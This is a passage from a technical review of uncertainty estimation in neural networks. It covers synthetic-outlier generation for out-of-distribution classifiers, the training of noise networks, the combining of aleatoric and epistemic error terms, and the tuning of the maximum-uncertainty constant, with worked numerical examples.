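4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until that distance is at least d⁻.

In the tank example with d⁻ = 5 °C, a point that starts at 12 °C wanders among the readings until it drops below −5 °C or rises above 30 °C. If the steps are small, it stops just beyond one of these limits, so the outliers cluster along the edge of the data without overlapping it.

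The word "soft" refers to a third setting, between 0 and 1, that lets the walk stop early with some probability. The closer the point still is to the data, the more likely it is to stop. When softness is above 0, d⁻ is only the most likely distance, and some outliers land closer. Only a softness of 0, which Möller and colleagues call hard Brownian offset, guarantees the minimum distance. Eggen and Midtfjord call their method soft Brownian offset, but the walk they describe always continues to the minimum distance. The guarantee they claim holds only for this hard version.

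The random walk follows the shape of the data better than the simpler method of placing outliers on a sphere. Möller and colleagues illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points. A sphere around both leaves the space between them empty, whereas the walk can end there if the space is wide enough. But any gap narrower than twice d⁻ stays empty, because every point in it is too close to one side or the other. For example, if there are no readings between 10 and 16 °C and d⁻ is 5, the classifier is trained on no outliers in that gap. There are also more outliers next to dense regions than next to sparse ones, because the starting points are drawn from the data.

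Möller and colleagues compared the recipes on 2,000 artificial sine waves. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. They then moved the compressed points, each made up of 20 numbers, and used the network to turn them back into waves. As a benchmark, they trained a detector on genuine outliers, whose frequencies came from the extreme ends of the original distribution. The detectors trained with the soft and hard walks scored 1 per cent lower than this benchmark, and the one trained with outliers on a sphere 2 per cent lower. The more elaborate method had almost no advantage on these data.

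The step size may be part of the reason. In the printed algorithm, each step adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction to standard normal noise in every variable, then multiplies the sum by d⁺. With D variables, a step is about d⁺ · √(D + 1) long. Möller and colleagues set both d⁺ and d⁻ to 2, so a step in 20 dimensions is about 9 units long. Most walks would then end after one step, far beyond the minimum distance, and the method would differ little from adding Gaussian noise once. To keep the outliers near the boundary, d⁺ has to shrink as the number of variables grows.

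### How large should the minimum distance be?

The minimum distance d⁻ has to exceed the usual spacing of the data. If a new, ordinary input typically lies 2 units from the nearest training point and d⁻ is 1, ordinary inputs are as far from the training set as the outliers are, and the classifier can hardly tell them apart.

Eggen and Midtfjord state that the minimum distance must increase "exponentially" with the number of dimensions because of the curse of dimensionality, but they give no derivation. We can check this for 1,000 training points whose variables are independent and standard normal. The distance from a typical new input to its nearest training point is about 0.001 with one variable, 0.06 with two, 1.8 with ten and 11 with a hundred. The distance rises very steeply at first, but when the number of variables d is large, it cannot grow much faster than √(2d), the typical distance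 between any two points, which is 14 for a hundred variables. The number of training points needed to keep the spacing constant does grow exponentially.

Given these figures, one practical way to choose d⁻ is to measure the distance from each held-out point to its nearest training point, then set d⁻ above nearly all of these distances. With a hundred variables, this puts the outliers almost as far from the nearest training point as two ordinary points are from each other, so it is much less meaningful to call them "near the boundary".

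### Two kinds of outlier for time series

Eggen and Midtfjord argue that the outliers should suit the application and cover its rare events. They therefore disturb the series in two ways.

They add a separate random amount to each past value to imitate abnormal local variability. If the temperatures on the last four days were 15, 16, 16 and 17 °C, the outlier might be 11, 19, 13 and 20 °C, where each value is ordinary but the jumps between them are unusual.

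To imitate an abnormal magnitude, the method disturbs the value at a given time as a whole rather than disturbing each lag separately. A temperature of 2 °C is common in January but is an outlier when paired with a date in July. The classifier can recognise such cases only because time is one of its inputs.

Other faults would need their own outliers. A stuck sensor, for example, repeats the same value, so its readings vary too little rather than too much. Neither design trains the classifier to detect this, because random disturbances will almost never make four values equal.

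### EpiOut's candidates and labels

Das and colleagues also want to keep outliers away from the data, but they do it by sorting and not by a random walk. They first train the prediction network, because its slope determines how widely they scatter the candidates. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Around each training point, draw 2d + 1 candidates from a normal distribution, or a multiple of that number, where d is the number of input variables.
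2. Compute the distance from each candidate to its nearest training point.
3. With N training points, take the N candidates with the smallest distances, replace each with its nearest training point and label it 0. Label all the others 1.

With 2d + 1 candidates, each training point has, on average, one outlier on each side along each variable, plus one candidate to be turned back into real data.

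The variance of the candidates along each variable is

**ν = 1 / (slope + c)**

The slope is the steepest rate at which any output of the fitted network changes with that variable. Here c is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero, not the classifier's output. With c = 0.01, a slope of 4 gives a variance of 0.25 and a slope of 0.5 gives 1.96. Where the predicted function changes quickly, a reading is informative only about its immediate surroundings, so outliers should begin close to it. A reading is informative about a wider area if the function is nearly flat there. Das and colleagues suggest setting c to about 1 while there are too few data to estimate the slope, then lowering it.

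Unlike plain noise, this makes the classifier depend on the prediction task. In the tank example, the pressures now influence where the outliers go, although the classifier still never receives them. But the slope is measured at the training points, so it gives little information about the function beyond them. Where the slope is 0, the variance is 100, so the nearest outliers may be far away. If the function bends sharply just past the last reading, the classifier will probably still treat the inputs there as familiar.

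To see what the sorting does, suppose there are four temperature readings, at 10, 11, 12 and 25 °C, and three candidates around each.

| Reading | Candidates | Distance to the nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7, 10.5, 11.2 | 3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| 11 | 8.5, 10.8, 13 | 1.5, 0.2, 1 |
| 12 | 10.1, 12.3, 15 | 0.1, 0.3, 3 |
| 25 | 22, 24, 28 | 3, 1, 3 |

The four closest candidates, 10.1, 10.8, 11.2 and 12.3, become 10, 11, 11 and 12 and get the label 0. The other eight keep their values and the label 1. One of these is 10.5, halfway between two readings, so the sorting reduces the overlap but does not remove it. Das and colleagues claim in one place that the process "ensures" separation and in another, more accurately, that it attempts to reduce the overlap.

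The reading at 25 °C is also missing from the classifier's training set. Its candidates were all farther away than those in the cluster, so none of them turned back into it, and the set contains only outliers around 25 °C. In general, isolated readings are the most likely to drop out. Losing them may suit an estimate of ignorance, since a single reading is weak evidence, but it means that the points labeled 0 don't include all the training data. Adding every training point with the label 0 would avoid this.

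Finding the nearest neighbours takes most of the computing time. Comparing every candidate with every training point takes a number of operations proportional to d · N². Das and colleagues reduce this to d · N · log(d · N) with a kd-tree, which divides the space into nested boxes so that a search can skip most of the points. With 10,000 training points and eight variables, there are 170,000 candidates, and the tree reduces the number of comparisons from 1.7 billion to a few million. Storage grows with N · d² because both the number of candidates and the length of each one grow with d. When measurements arrive one at a time, the set can be updated in time proportional to log N, which suits the robots Das and colleagues had in mind.

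The recipe becomes impractical for images. Each 784-pixel image requires 1,569 candidates, which comes to 94 million for the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Kd-trees also lose most of their advantage with so many variables.

### Training a network to generate outliers

The recipes so far disturb inputs at random, which produces speckled images but never a plausible picture of something new. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers* therefore trains a generator to make the outliers. As in UQGAN, Lee and colleagues train the generator against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. They train the image classifier at the same time. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real and for which the image classifier gives every class the same probability. The classifier learns to give these equal probabilities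 for generated images and to predict the correct class for real ones.

The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real, which keeps them close to the data, and that the classifier is uncertain about, which keeps them away from regions where it is confident. Lee and colleagues expected these conflicting objectives to produce images on the low-density edge of the data. Their classifier indicates an outlier by assigning equal probability to every class, but the same images could be used to train an OOD classifier with labels 0 and 1.

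In practice the generator may cover only part of that edge. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) examined the demonstration in which generated points surrounded a two-dimensional cloud of data. The classifier had already been trained on outliers placed close to the data, so the generator probably learned to put points where those outliers had been. When all the networks were trained together from the start, the generated points came close to the data but left parts of the boundary uncovered, even after much tuning. The loss rewards each generated point for being in a suitable location but does not require the points to spread out.

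*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) avoids this by disturbing every training point, as the noise recipe does, but in a chosen direction. Real images occupy a curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The method creates one group of outliers by moving each training point off this surface, and a second group that stays on the surface but lies at the edge of the data. In low-dimensional examples, the outliers enclose the data. Möller and colleagues object that finding the directions requires a matrix of derivatives over the whole dataset, which takes a lot of computation, and that the generator works poorly on large images.

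In UQGAN, Oberdiek and colleagues keep the adversarial training but have the generator surround each image class separately, so it never has to enclose an irregular dataset all at once. An outlier for the class "cat" may even be an ordinary dog. Another loss term measures the angles between generated points as seen from a training point and pushes the points apart, which spreads the outliers around the class instead of leaving them on one side. In low dimensions, this works without first giving the generator any ready-made outliers.

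The gain was large on photographs. Oberdiek and colleagues trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five and on four other datasets. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier receives a higher score than a random familiar image, written as a percentage. UQGAN reached 86.5, against 73.3 for the method of Lee and colleagues and 72.5 for a classifier like UQGAN's trained without generated images. Training on real images from the test datasets gave 91.4, so the generated images closed about three quarters of the gap between using no generated images and using real outliers. UQGAN showed no such gain on handwritten digits, where it reached 98.0 and the method of Lee and colleagues reached 98.2.

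UQGAN's generator works in the compressed space of an autoencoder, as does the random walk of Möller and colleagues. A small change in that space alters an object's shape or style rather than single pixels, so the thin shell of speckled images does not arise. The decoder, which turns the compressed features back into an image, can be any generative model. One option is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. One can also leave out the decoder and train the OOD classifier on the compressed features. This saves computing time, but the classifier then cannot separate inputs that share the same features, as with SDE-Net's first layers.

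The decoder limits which outliers the classifier is trained on. It has learned to generate images similar to the training data, so it rarely produces pixel patterns not found in such images. Oberdiek and colleagues acknowledge that working in the compressed space therefore removes adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes designed to mislead a classifier, so their classifier is not trained to detect them.

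## How is the noise term learned and combined with the classifier?

The noise network learns from the prediction network's errors, so the noise term σ_a(x) also reflects the prediction network's faults. The noise term and the epistemic term must then be combined into one error bar, and the choice of rule can change its width by about 40 per cent.

### Training in three stages

Eggen and Midtfjord train the three networks of the Delay-SDE-net one after another:

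1. Fit the drift network f. The forecast is the latest value plus f·Δt, and training brings it as close as possible to the observed next value, ignoring the random term.
2. Freeze the drift network and compute its residuals, the differences between forecasts and observations, on the training data. Fit the noise network so that σ_a²·Δt matches the squared residuals.
3. Train the OOD classifier on real inputs and synthetic outliers, without outcomes or residuals.

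The second stage uses σ_a²·Δt because that is the variance of the random disturbance over one step. The noise network cannot match every squared residual, because nearly identical inputs have different residuals. The squared-error loss is smallest when σ_a²·Δt equals the average of their squared residuals, which is the variance. Suppose the residuals near 15 °C in the tank example are −3, −1, 1 and 2 kilopascals. Their squares average 3.75, so with Δt = 1 the noise network should return σ_a = 1.94, close to the gauge's true scatter of 2. If the same residuals came from a time series with Δt = 0.25, σ_a would be 3.87, because it measures the noise over a full unit of time.

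The printed objective does not square the difference between σ_a²·Δt and the squared residual. For a single series it is an absolute difference, so the best output is the median squared residual. With normally distributed noise, this median is 0.455 times the variance. A program that followed the formula literally would report a standard deviation of 1.35 kilopascals instead of 2. Squaring the difference avoids this underestimate.

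For forecasts several steps ahead, the drift network takes its own earlier forecasts as inputs. The noise network then learns the variance summed over all the steps, using only what was known at the start. The classifier also runs once, at the start, and its output applies to the whole forecast.

### Why the networks train separately

Because the noise network is trained after the drift network is finished, fitting the noise cannot change the forecasts. Separate training also gives the noise network a fixed target, since the residuals would keep shrinking if the drift network were still improving. Eggen and Midtfjord also cite earlier work in which the prediction task biased the uncertainty estimate when one network learned both.

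In EpiOut, Das and colleagues train the prediction and the noise together, and the classifier afterwards. For an observation y, a prediction μ and a noise estimate σ, the Gaussian likelihood leads to the loss

**(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ · ln σ²**

A larger σ lowers the first term and raises the second. If μ is fixed, the best σ² is the average squared error, the same target as in the Delay-SDE-net. In joint training, however, σ also determines how strongly each observation influences the prediction. This influence is (y − μ)/σ², so an error of 2 has an influence of 8 when σ is 0.5, but only 0.5 when σ is 2. This weighting makes sense once σ is correct, since more precise observations should have more influence. But early in training, σ may be large only because the network has not yet fitted a region, and the large σ then slows the fitting.

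Conversely, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, point out that the likelihood can grow without limit as the variance shrinks towards 0. This happens when the prediction passes exactly through an observation. In practice, programmers prevent this by setting an arbitrary minimum for σ.

Classical statistical methods fit the average first and the variance second. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) applies this order to neural networks. Its two-stage method gave the test observations a higher likelihood than an ensemble of jointly trained networks did on six of nine standard regression datasets, a lower likelihood on two, and the same likelihood on one. The order of training may not explain the whole gain, because the noise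 network also receives the first network's frozen prediction as an input.

SDE-Net has no separate noise network. For regression, its last layer outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and Kong and colleagues take the average variance over the ten random runs as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the spread of the results across runs, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. If the results are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation will typically be off by about a quarter. The Delay-SDE-net and EpiOut avoid this sampling error because they compute both terms directly.

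### Model error counts as noise

A residual contains the noise in the observation and the error of the model. If the two are unrelated, their squares add on average:

**average squared residual = noise variance + average squared model error**

If the gauge readings scatter by 2 kilopascals and the predictions are typically wrong by 1.5, the noise network will learn √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5 kilopascals. Eggen and Midtfjord acknowledge that the learned noise includes prediction error. They describe σ_a as the noise given the model, and note that the same holds for every model that learns its noise from residuals.

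The total error bar is still accurate, since new readings will miss the predictions by about 2.5 kilopascals. But the extra half kilopascal is wrongly counted as noise, which matters when a decision depends on separating noise from epistemic uncertainty. An active-learning algorithm that avoids noisy regions might skip one where the network fits badly for lack of readings, even though more readings would improve the fit. The roles of σ_a and the classifier also overlap, because where data are sparse, the residuals reflect both the misfit of the model family and the shortage of readings.

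Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* by generating 1,000 points from a known curve and adding noise of known variance. They fitted the curve with a Bayesian neural network and with an ensemble of five networks, then estimated the noise variance with the Gaussian likelihood and with their own denoising method.

| Prediction model and noise estimate | True variance 0.5 | True variance 1 | True variance 8 |
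|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, standard | 2.41 | 3.20 | 10.35 |
| Bayesian network, denoising | 1.12 | 1.87 | 9.03 |
| Ensemble, standard | 2.53 | 2.60 | 10.54 |
| Ensemble, denoising | 1.77 | 2.28 | 9.34 |

With the Bayesian network, the standard estimate is too high by 1.9 to 2.4 at all three noise levels. The formula predicts a steady excess if the model error stays about the same. The excess is therefore largest relative to the true variance when the data are precise. The estimate is almost five times the true variance when that variance is 0.5, but only 29 per cent too high when it is 8. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the distance labels of indoor photographs. The standard method estimated 0.11 for a variance of 0.01, and 1.09 for a variance of 1. The original labels also contain some noise, so part of that excess may be actual label noise.

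### Removing the noise from the data

The denoising method gives every training point an adjustable number, a guess at its noise in standard deviations. During training, the program multiplies this guess by the estimated standard deviation, subtracts the product from the observation, and adjusts both the guess and the estimate to bring the cleaned observation close to the prediction. After each update, it rescales the guesses to mean 0 and variance 1, as real noise in these units would have in a large sample. The prediction model does not change.

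For noise of constant size, Zhang and colleagues show that the result approaches the noise variance plus the variance of the model error. The method therefore removes only the part of the model error that is the same everywhere. It recovers the correct noise standard deviation of 2 kilopascals if the tank predictions are 1.5 kilopascals too low at every temperature, but gives 2.5 if they are 1.5 too low at half the temperatures and 1.5 too high at the other half.

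This leaves part of the improvement in the table unexplained. By the formula, a drop from 2.41 to 1.12 requires predictions that are off by 1.1 on average in the same direction. That would be surprising for a network trained on squared error, because it can remove such an offset by adjusting a single weight. Some of the gain may come from how the training ran. Zhang and colleagues say that their estimate remains biased. When the noise varies with the input, they also have to divide the data into segments and rescale the guesses in each, which requires many data points.

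### Overfitting makes the residuals too small

The formula for the average squared residual assumes that noise and model error are unrelated. This holds for new observations but not for the training data, because the network has adjusted its predictions to the noise in that data. A flexible network's training residuals are therefore smaller than the noise.

In linear regression with p adjustable weights and n readings, the average squared residual on the training data is (1 − p/n) times the noise variance. With 100 readings, 36 weights and a noise standard deviation of 2 kilopascals, the root-mean-square residual is 1.6 kilopascals. The root-mean-square error on new readings at the same inputs is 2.33 kilopascals, which is larger than the noise because the curve was partly fitted to the noise in the training data. A neural network with more weights than readings can reduce its training residuals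 almost to zero, and σ_a then shrinks with them.

The Delay-SDE-net can have this fault because its drift and noise networks use the same training data. A simple remedy is to compute the residuals on data that the drift network has not used. To do this without giving up the held-out data, one can split the training set into five parts, train five temporary drift networks that each leave out one part, and collect the residuals from the parts left out. The noise estimate then includes model error again, but it no longer understates the size of the prediction errors.

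Overfitting lowers the estimate of σ_a and model error raises it, so a plausible value may result from the two effects cancelling. All the estimates in the table were too high, so model error outweighed overfitting there. A larger network trained for longer on fewer points could reverse this.

### Adding standard deviations or variances

Each step of the Delay-SDE-net adds a disturbance of (σ_a + σ_e·c)·√Δt·Z. Both terms multiply the same random number Z, so their standard deviations add. With σ_a = 1, σ_e = 3, c = 0.5 and Δt = 1, the epistemic standard deviation is 1.5 and the total is 2.5. If each term had its own independent random number, the variances would add, and the total standard deviation would be √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.80.

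Both rules are special cases of one formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the noise and the epistemic error:

**total variance = σ_a² + (σ_e·c)² + 2ρ · σ_a · σ_e·c**

Adding standard deviations assumes ρ = 1. In the tank example, the gauge would then read too high exactly when the network predicts too low, and by a proportional amount. Adding variances assumes ρ = 0, which is more natural because the noise in a future reading cannot have influenced the training. Bramlage and Curio add variances to define total uncertainty, and the two parts of SDE-Net's estimate combine in the same way. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, adding standard deviations gives the largest possible total for the two terms. This is cautious, but it will usually make the error bar too wide.

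Tuning σ_e to observed errors only partly corrects this. With σ_e = 1.61 instead of 3, adding standard deviations gives a total of 1.80 at c = 0.5. At c = 1 it gives 2.61, whereas adding variances with σ_e = 3 gives 3.16. A constant tuned for one rule is therefore wrong for the other.

Two implementation details can make the sum wrong. Stage 2 fits only σ_a², so a noise network without a positive output layer could return −1 as easily as 1, which would make the total −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 instead of 2.5. The program also needs to treat the time step consistently, because √Δt multiplies both terms in the model equation but only σ_a in the formula that Eggen and Midtfjord use to tune σ_e. The two formulas agree when Δt = 1, but with Δt = 0.25, the example gives 1.25 by the model equation and 2.0 by the tuning formula.

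### If the classifier's output is a probability

If c were the probability that an input is OOD, as Eggen and Midtfjord describe it, the error bar would be different. Suppose the epistemic error has standard deviation σ_e when the input is OOD and is zero otherwise. The average squared error is then c·σ_e², not (c·σ_e)². In the example, the epistemic variance would be 4.5 instead of 2.25, and the total standard deviation would be √(1 + 4.5) = 2.35.

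| c | Standard deviations add | Variances add | Mixture, with epistemic variance c·σ_e² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The mixture makes the largest difference when c is small, because it gives an epistemic standard deviation of √c·σ_e rather than σ_e·c. With σ_e = 20 kilopascals and c = 0.01, the mixture gives 2 kilopascals and the product gives 0.2. The mixture's value is larger because a 1 per cent chance of a 20-kilopascal error contributes much more to the variance than a certain error of 0.2 kilopascals.

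A single standard deviation describes such a mixture poorly. With gauge noise of 2 kilopascals, the total standard deviation is 2.83 kilopascals, so the usual 95 per cent range is ±5.5 kilopascals. This range would contain 99.4 per cent of the errors on familiar inputs but only 22 per cent of those on OOD inputs. Reliable ranges require treating familiar and OOD inputs separately.

The mixture also requires c to be a true probability in use, which neither loss guarantees. Where the linear loss drives c to 0 or 1, c·σ_e and √c·σ_e are equal. In the original formula, c·σ_e, intermediate values of c represent how unfamiliar an input is, and only experiments can show whether the error grows in proportion to c.

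### The noise estimate far from the data

All these sums include σ_a(x), which has no training target outside the data. Suppose the noise network happens to return 30 kilopascals at 45 °C, where c is 0.98 and σ_e is 20. Adding standard deviations gives a total of 49.6 kilopascals, most of which comes from the noise network, even though it had no training data at this temperature. σ_e caps the epistemic term but does not limit the total.

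One remedy is to extend the mixture so that it replaces the noise estimate on OOD inputs instead of adding to it:

**total variance = (1 − c) · σ_a² + c · σ_out²**

Here σ_out is the total standard deviation assumed for OOD inputs. If it is 20 kilopascals, the total at 45 °C is 20.2 kilopascals. The noise network still affects the total, but much less.

Segonne and colleagues train the variance network itself on pseudo-inputs, which are artificial inputs outside the training data but near it. They fit the mean first, so this extra training cannot harm the predicted mean. The variance network outputs two numbers, α and β, which describe a gamma distribution over possible values of the precision (1 divided by the variance). The predicted variance is β/(α − 1).

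On real inputs, training fits this distribution to the observations and pulls it gently towards a prior distribution chosen in advance. Pseudo-inputs have no observations, so there training only pulls the distribution towards the prior. With a prior of α = 3 and β = 8, for example, the predicted variance outside the data moves towards 8/(3 − 1) = 4. In a demonstration with artificial data, the variance levelled off at an arbitrary value without pseudo-inputs, but reached the intended level with pseudo-inputs close to the data.

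The prior has a role similar to σ_e, and someone has to choose it. Segonne and colleagues match it to the noise seen in the data. In the tank example, this would give an error bar of only about 2 kilopascals at 45 °C, so a prior meant to represent ignorance would have to be wider.

Segonne and colleagues tested their method on 24 regression datasets, some with a gap cut into the training data. It gave the best average log-likelihood on only two, while the same method without pseudo-inputs was best on five and a Bayesian neural network on eleven. They attribute their method's poorer likelihood to its wider error bars, and accept it in exchange for safer estimates.

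Actual errors outside the data are sometimes available, though neither the classifier nor the pseudo-inputs use them. Bramlage and Curio tested a network that estimates distances from indoor photographs. Their variance network, trained on the ordinary data, was poor at separating mirrored photographs from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.97 for an ensemble. It improved greatly after they added blurred and otherwise altered photographs to its training data. Blurring a photograph does not change the distances in the room, so the correct distances are still known and the real error can serve as the target. This method does not work for the tank, because changing a recorded temperature from 20 to 45 °C does not reveal the pressure at 45 °C.

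## How is the maximum-uncertainty constant chosen?

The classifier's output is multiplied by the constant σ_e to give the epistemic standard deviation, so doubling σ_e doubles every estimate. The user has to set σ_e from prediction errors on validation data or from knowledge of how wrong the model could be on the outliers, because training the classifier doesn't determine it.

### A safeguard that became a unit of error

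Kong and colleagues introduced σ_max to stop SDE-Net's diffusion output from growing without limit during training, and almost any finite value does this. Eggen and Midtfjord kept the product but interpreted it as the standard deviation of a forecast, so the constant must also be the right size.

Their theory also requires the cap, but doesn't show how to choose its value. They derive an upper bound on the distance between the Delay-SDE-net and the process that generated the data. One term in the bound is σ_e², the largest possible value of the squared epistemic term. Adding neurons shrinks the terms from the drift and noise networks, but not this one. The bound is tightest when σ_e is 0, because the true process contains no epistemic disturbance.

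Kong and colleagues used very different values of σ_max in different tasks, and changed them along the way.

| Task | σ_max during training | σ_max at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20 | 500 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5 | 500 |
| Release year of a song | 0.01, then 0.5 from epoch 30 of 60 | 0.5 |

They chose the smaller training values for images to make training more stable. This helps partly because the gradient of g is σ_max times the gradient of c. At the same learning rate, a σ_max of 500 would make each weight update 25 times as large as a σ_max of 20 would.

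Raising the constant after training leaves the weights unchanged but enlarges the random pushes for familiar images too. A house number with c = 0.001 gets a push of size 0.005 in training and 0.5 at test time, and the later layers were never trained on pushes that large. SDE-Net still classified 94.2 per cent of the house numbers correctly, so c was probably tiny for most of them.

These values scale the disturbances to the network's internal state, so they are not errors in the units of the prediction. The final layer can stretch or shrink a disturbance when it turns that state into a prediction. For the songs, Kong and colleagues rescaled the release year to variance 1, but a σ_max of 0.5 still does not mean half a standard deviation of the release year.

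Their test of detecting foreign inputs in regression could not reveal a badly chosen scale. It ranked inputs by the variance of the predictions, and multiplying every variance by four leaves the ranking as it was. The scale does matter in their active-learning test, where the probability of choosing a data point for labelling is proportional to

**(1 + epistemic variance / aleatoric variance)²**

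If the ratio of variances is 1 for an unfamiliar song and 0.01 for a familiar one, the unfamiliar song is 3.9 times as likely to be chosen. If doubling σ_max quadruples both epistemic variances, the unfamiliar song becomes 23 times as likely to be chosen. Kong and colleagues reused the settings from the detection test here and did not report how the results change with σ_max.

### The labels contain no scale

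The classifier can't supply σ_e because σ_e depends on the units of the predicted quantity, and the classifier's training data don't. If the engineer in the tank example records the pressure in pascals instead of kilopascals, every prediction error becomes 1,000 times as large, and σ_e has to grow by the same factor. The classifier's training set stays the same because it contains only temperatures and the labels 0 and 1.

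Suppose two tanks differ in the same way. Both have readings at the same temperatures between 0 and 25 °C, but only one has a relief valve, which opens at 35 °C. A network that has learned how pressure rises below 25 °C may predict well at 45 °C for the tank without the valve and badly for the tank with it. The two tanks' classifiers are identical, so they give the same output at 45 °C.

Making σ_e a trainable weight in the min-max loss wouldn't determine the constant either, because training would increase it without limit, just as it would increase SDE-Net's g without the cap. Information about the scale has to come from outcomes or from someone who knows the system.

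### Tuning on validation errors

Eggen and Midtfjord offer two ways to set σ_e. The first treats it as a tuning parameter. After training all three networks, the user takes validation data and looks for the σ_e that brings the predicted variance closest to the squared residuals e²:

**min over σ_e of the average of | (σ_e·c + σ_a·√Δt)² − e² |**

Here σ_a is the noise already learned from the training residuals, and it stays fixed. For a single point with c = 0.5, σ_a·√Δt = 1 and a squared residual of 9, the total standard deviation has to be 3, so σ_e·0.5 = 3 − 1 = 2 and σ_e = 4. With many points, the same σ_e has to be used for all of them.

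The constant also depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. Errors usually grow with the forecast horizon, but the classifier gives the same c for tomorrow as for next week. Eggen and Midtfjord therefore tune a separate σ_e for each horizon. As printed, however, each σ_e is a single number for both quantities their stratosphere model predicts, wind in metres per second and temperature in kelvin. A separate constant for each quantity would be safer unless the user first rescales the two series to comparable units.

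The paper doesn't report any of the tuned values of σ_e, so readers can't judge whether they were sensible. Its appendix does list the learning rate and number of training steps for every horizon. For the wind data, the paper describes thirty years of training data and ten years of test data but no separate validation years, so it's unclear which residuals the tuning used.

Eggen and Midtfjord say they used the tuned values for their table of results but a higher σ_e in their plots, "for illustration". The tuned epistemic term may have been too small to see clearly in the plots. Because the plotted 95 per cent intervals use the higher value, they are not evidence that the tuning works.

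The tuned σ_e also absorbs errors that have nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of overfitting, σ_a would be 1.6 kilopascals, although the typical error on new readings is 2.33 kilopascals. If the classifier gives c = 0.02 at ordinary temperatures, σ_e has to be 0.73/0.02 = 36.5 kilopascals to make up the missing 0.73 kilopascals there. The tuned error bar would then be right at 15 °C but could be far too wide at 45 °C. Computing σ_a from held-out residuals before tuning σ_e avoids this.

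### Two unfamiliar points among a hundred

Ordinary validation data contain few unfamiliar inputs, so the familiar majority can outweigh them when the constant is chosen. For example, suppose 100 validation points all have σ_a·√Δt = 1. At 98 of them the squared residual is 1, so the noise term alone is already correct. The other two are unfamiliar, with c = 0.5 and a squared residual of 9, and matching their residuals requires σ_e = 4.

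If the classifier gives c = 0.01 at the 98 familiar points, setting σ_e to 4 raises the predicted variance at each of them from 1 to 1.04² = 1.0816. This adds 98 × 0.0816 = 8.0 to the total loss. But it removes an error of 8 at each of the two unfamiliar points, which reduces the loss by 16, so the best σ_e is 4.

If the classifier gives c = 0.03 instead, the variance at the familiar points rises to 1.12² = 1.25. This adds 24.9 to the loss, while the saving is still only 16. The best σ_e is therefore 0, so the method assigns no epistemic uncertainty to any point, although the classifier separates the two groups almost as well as before.

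The best σ_e stays at 4 until c at the familiar points reaches 0.0196, then drops to 0 without taking any value in between. This happens because the total loss is concave between 0 and 4, so its minimum is always at one end. Training the classifier slightly longer or shorter could cause the drop.

Much of the problem comes from using absolute differences. Squaring them gives the two large errors more weight, since an error of 8 contributes 64 and an error of 0.25 contributes about 0.06. A user could also choose the σ_e that maximizes the Gaussian likelihood of the validation residuals. The table shows the best σ_e for each criterion.

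| Criterion | c = 0.01 at familiar points | c = 0.03 | c = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared difference | 3.99 | 3.91 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 3.53 | 2.46 | 0.33 |

The last column uses the output that cross-entropy gave at the centre of the bell-curve example, where outliers overlapped with the data. In that case, no criterion gives a value near 4. Because c is 0.31 at familiar points and 0.5 at unfamiliar ones, a σ_e large enough for the unfamiliar points is far too large for the familiar ones. Better tuning cannot fix this, since the classifier hardly separates the two groups.

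The best constant also depends on how the two terms are combined. If the variances add instead of the standard deviations, the predicted variance at familiar points increases by only c²·σ_e², without the much larger cross term 2·σ_a·σ_e·c. The best constant under the absolute loss is then 5.66, and it drops to 0 only when c at the familiar points exceeds 0.071.

A single large residual can dominate the squared differences. If one of the two unfamiliar points has a squared residual of 81 instead of 9, the σ_e that best fits those two points rises from 4 to 11.4. The absolute loss instead underestimates σ_e, because it fits the median squared residual. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation 3, that median is only 4.1, which corresponds to a σ_e of about 2.

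Two points are too few, whatever the criterion. A standard deviation estimated from n independent errors is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2n), which is roughly half for two points and a tenth for fifty. A validation set with 2 per cent unfamiliar inputs would need 2,500 points to contain fifty of them.

### Using knowledge of the outliers

The second route that Eggen and Midtfjord offer is to set σ_e from knowledge about the outliers. They give no formula, but a simple bound follows from how fast the true function and the network's prediction can change. Let x be an outlier at distance d from the nearest training point. If the slope of the true function is never steeper than L, and that of the prediction never steeper than M, then

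**error at x ≤ error at the training point + (L + M)·d**

The true value can move away from its value at the training point by at most L·d, and the prediction can move in the opposite direction by at most M·d.

In the tank example, suppose the engineer knows that the pressure never changes by more than 0.6 kilopascals per degree, and the network's curve rises by 0.4 kilopascals per degree beyond 25 °C. The gap between the network's prediction and the true pressure can then grow by up to 1 kilopascal per degree. If the farthest outliers are at 45 °C, 20 degrees beyond the last reading, the error there is at most 20 kilopascals plus the small error at 25 °C.

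This figure is a worst case, whereas σ_e is a standard deviation. If every error between −20 and +20 kilopascals is equally likely, the standard deviation is 20/√3, or about 11.5 kilopascals. Using 20 is more cautious, which suits an application where an underestimate does more harm than an unnecessary warning.

The distance used in the bound depends on how the outliers are generated. If they extend only 5 degrees beyond the data, the bound is about 5 kilopascals, and if noise scatters them up to 20 degrees away, it is 20. Both classifiers may still return values near 1 at 45 °C. A constant based on outliers close to the data fits the edge of the data but is too small everywhere beyond it. The distance should therefore come from the inputs the model is likely to receive in use, not only from the outliers used to train the classifier.

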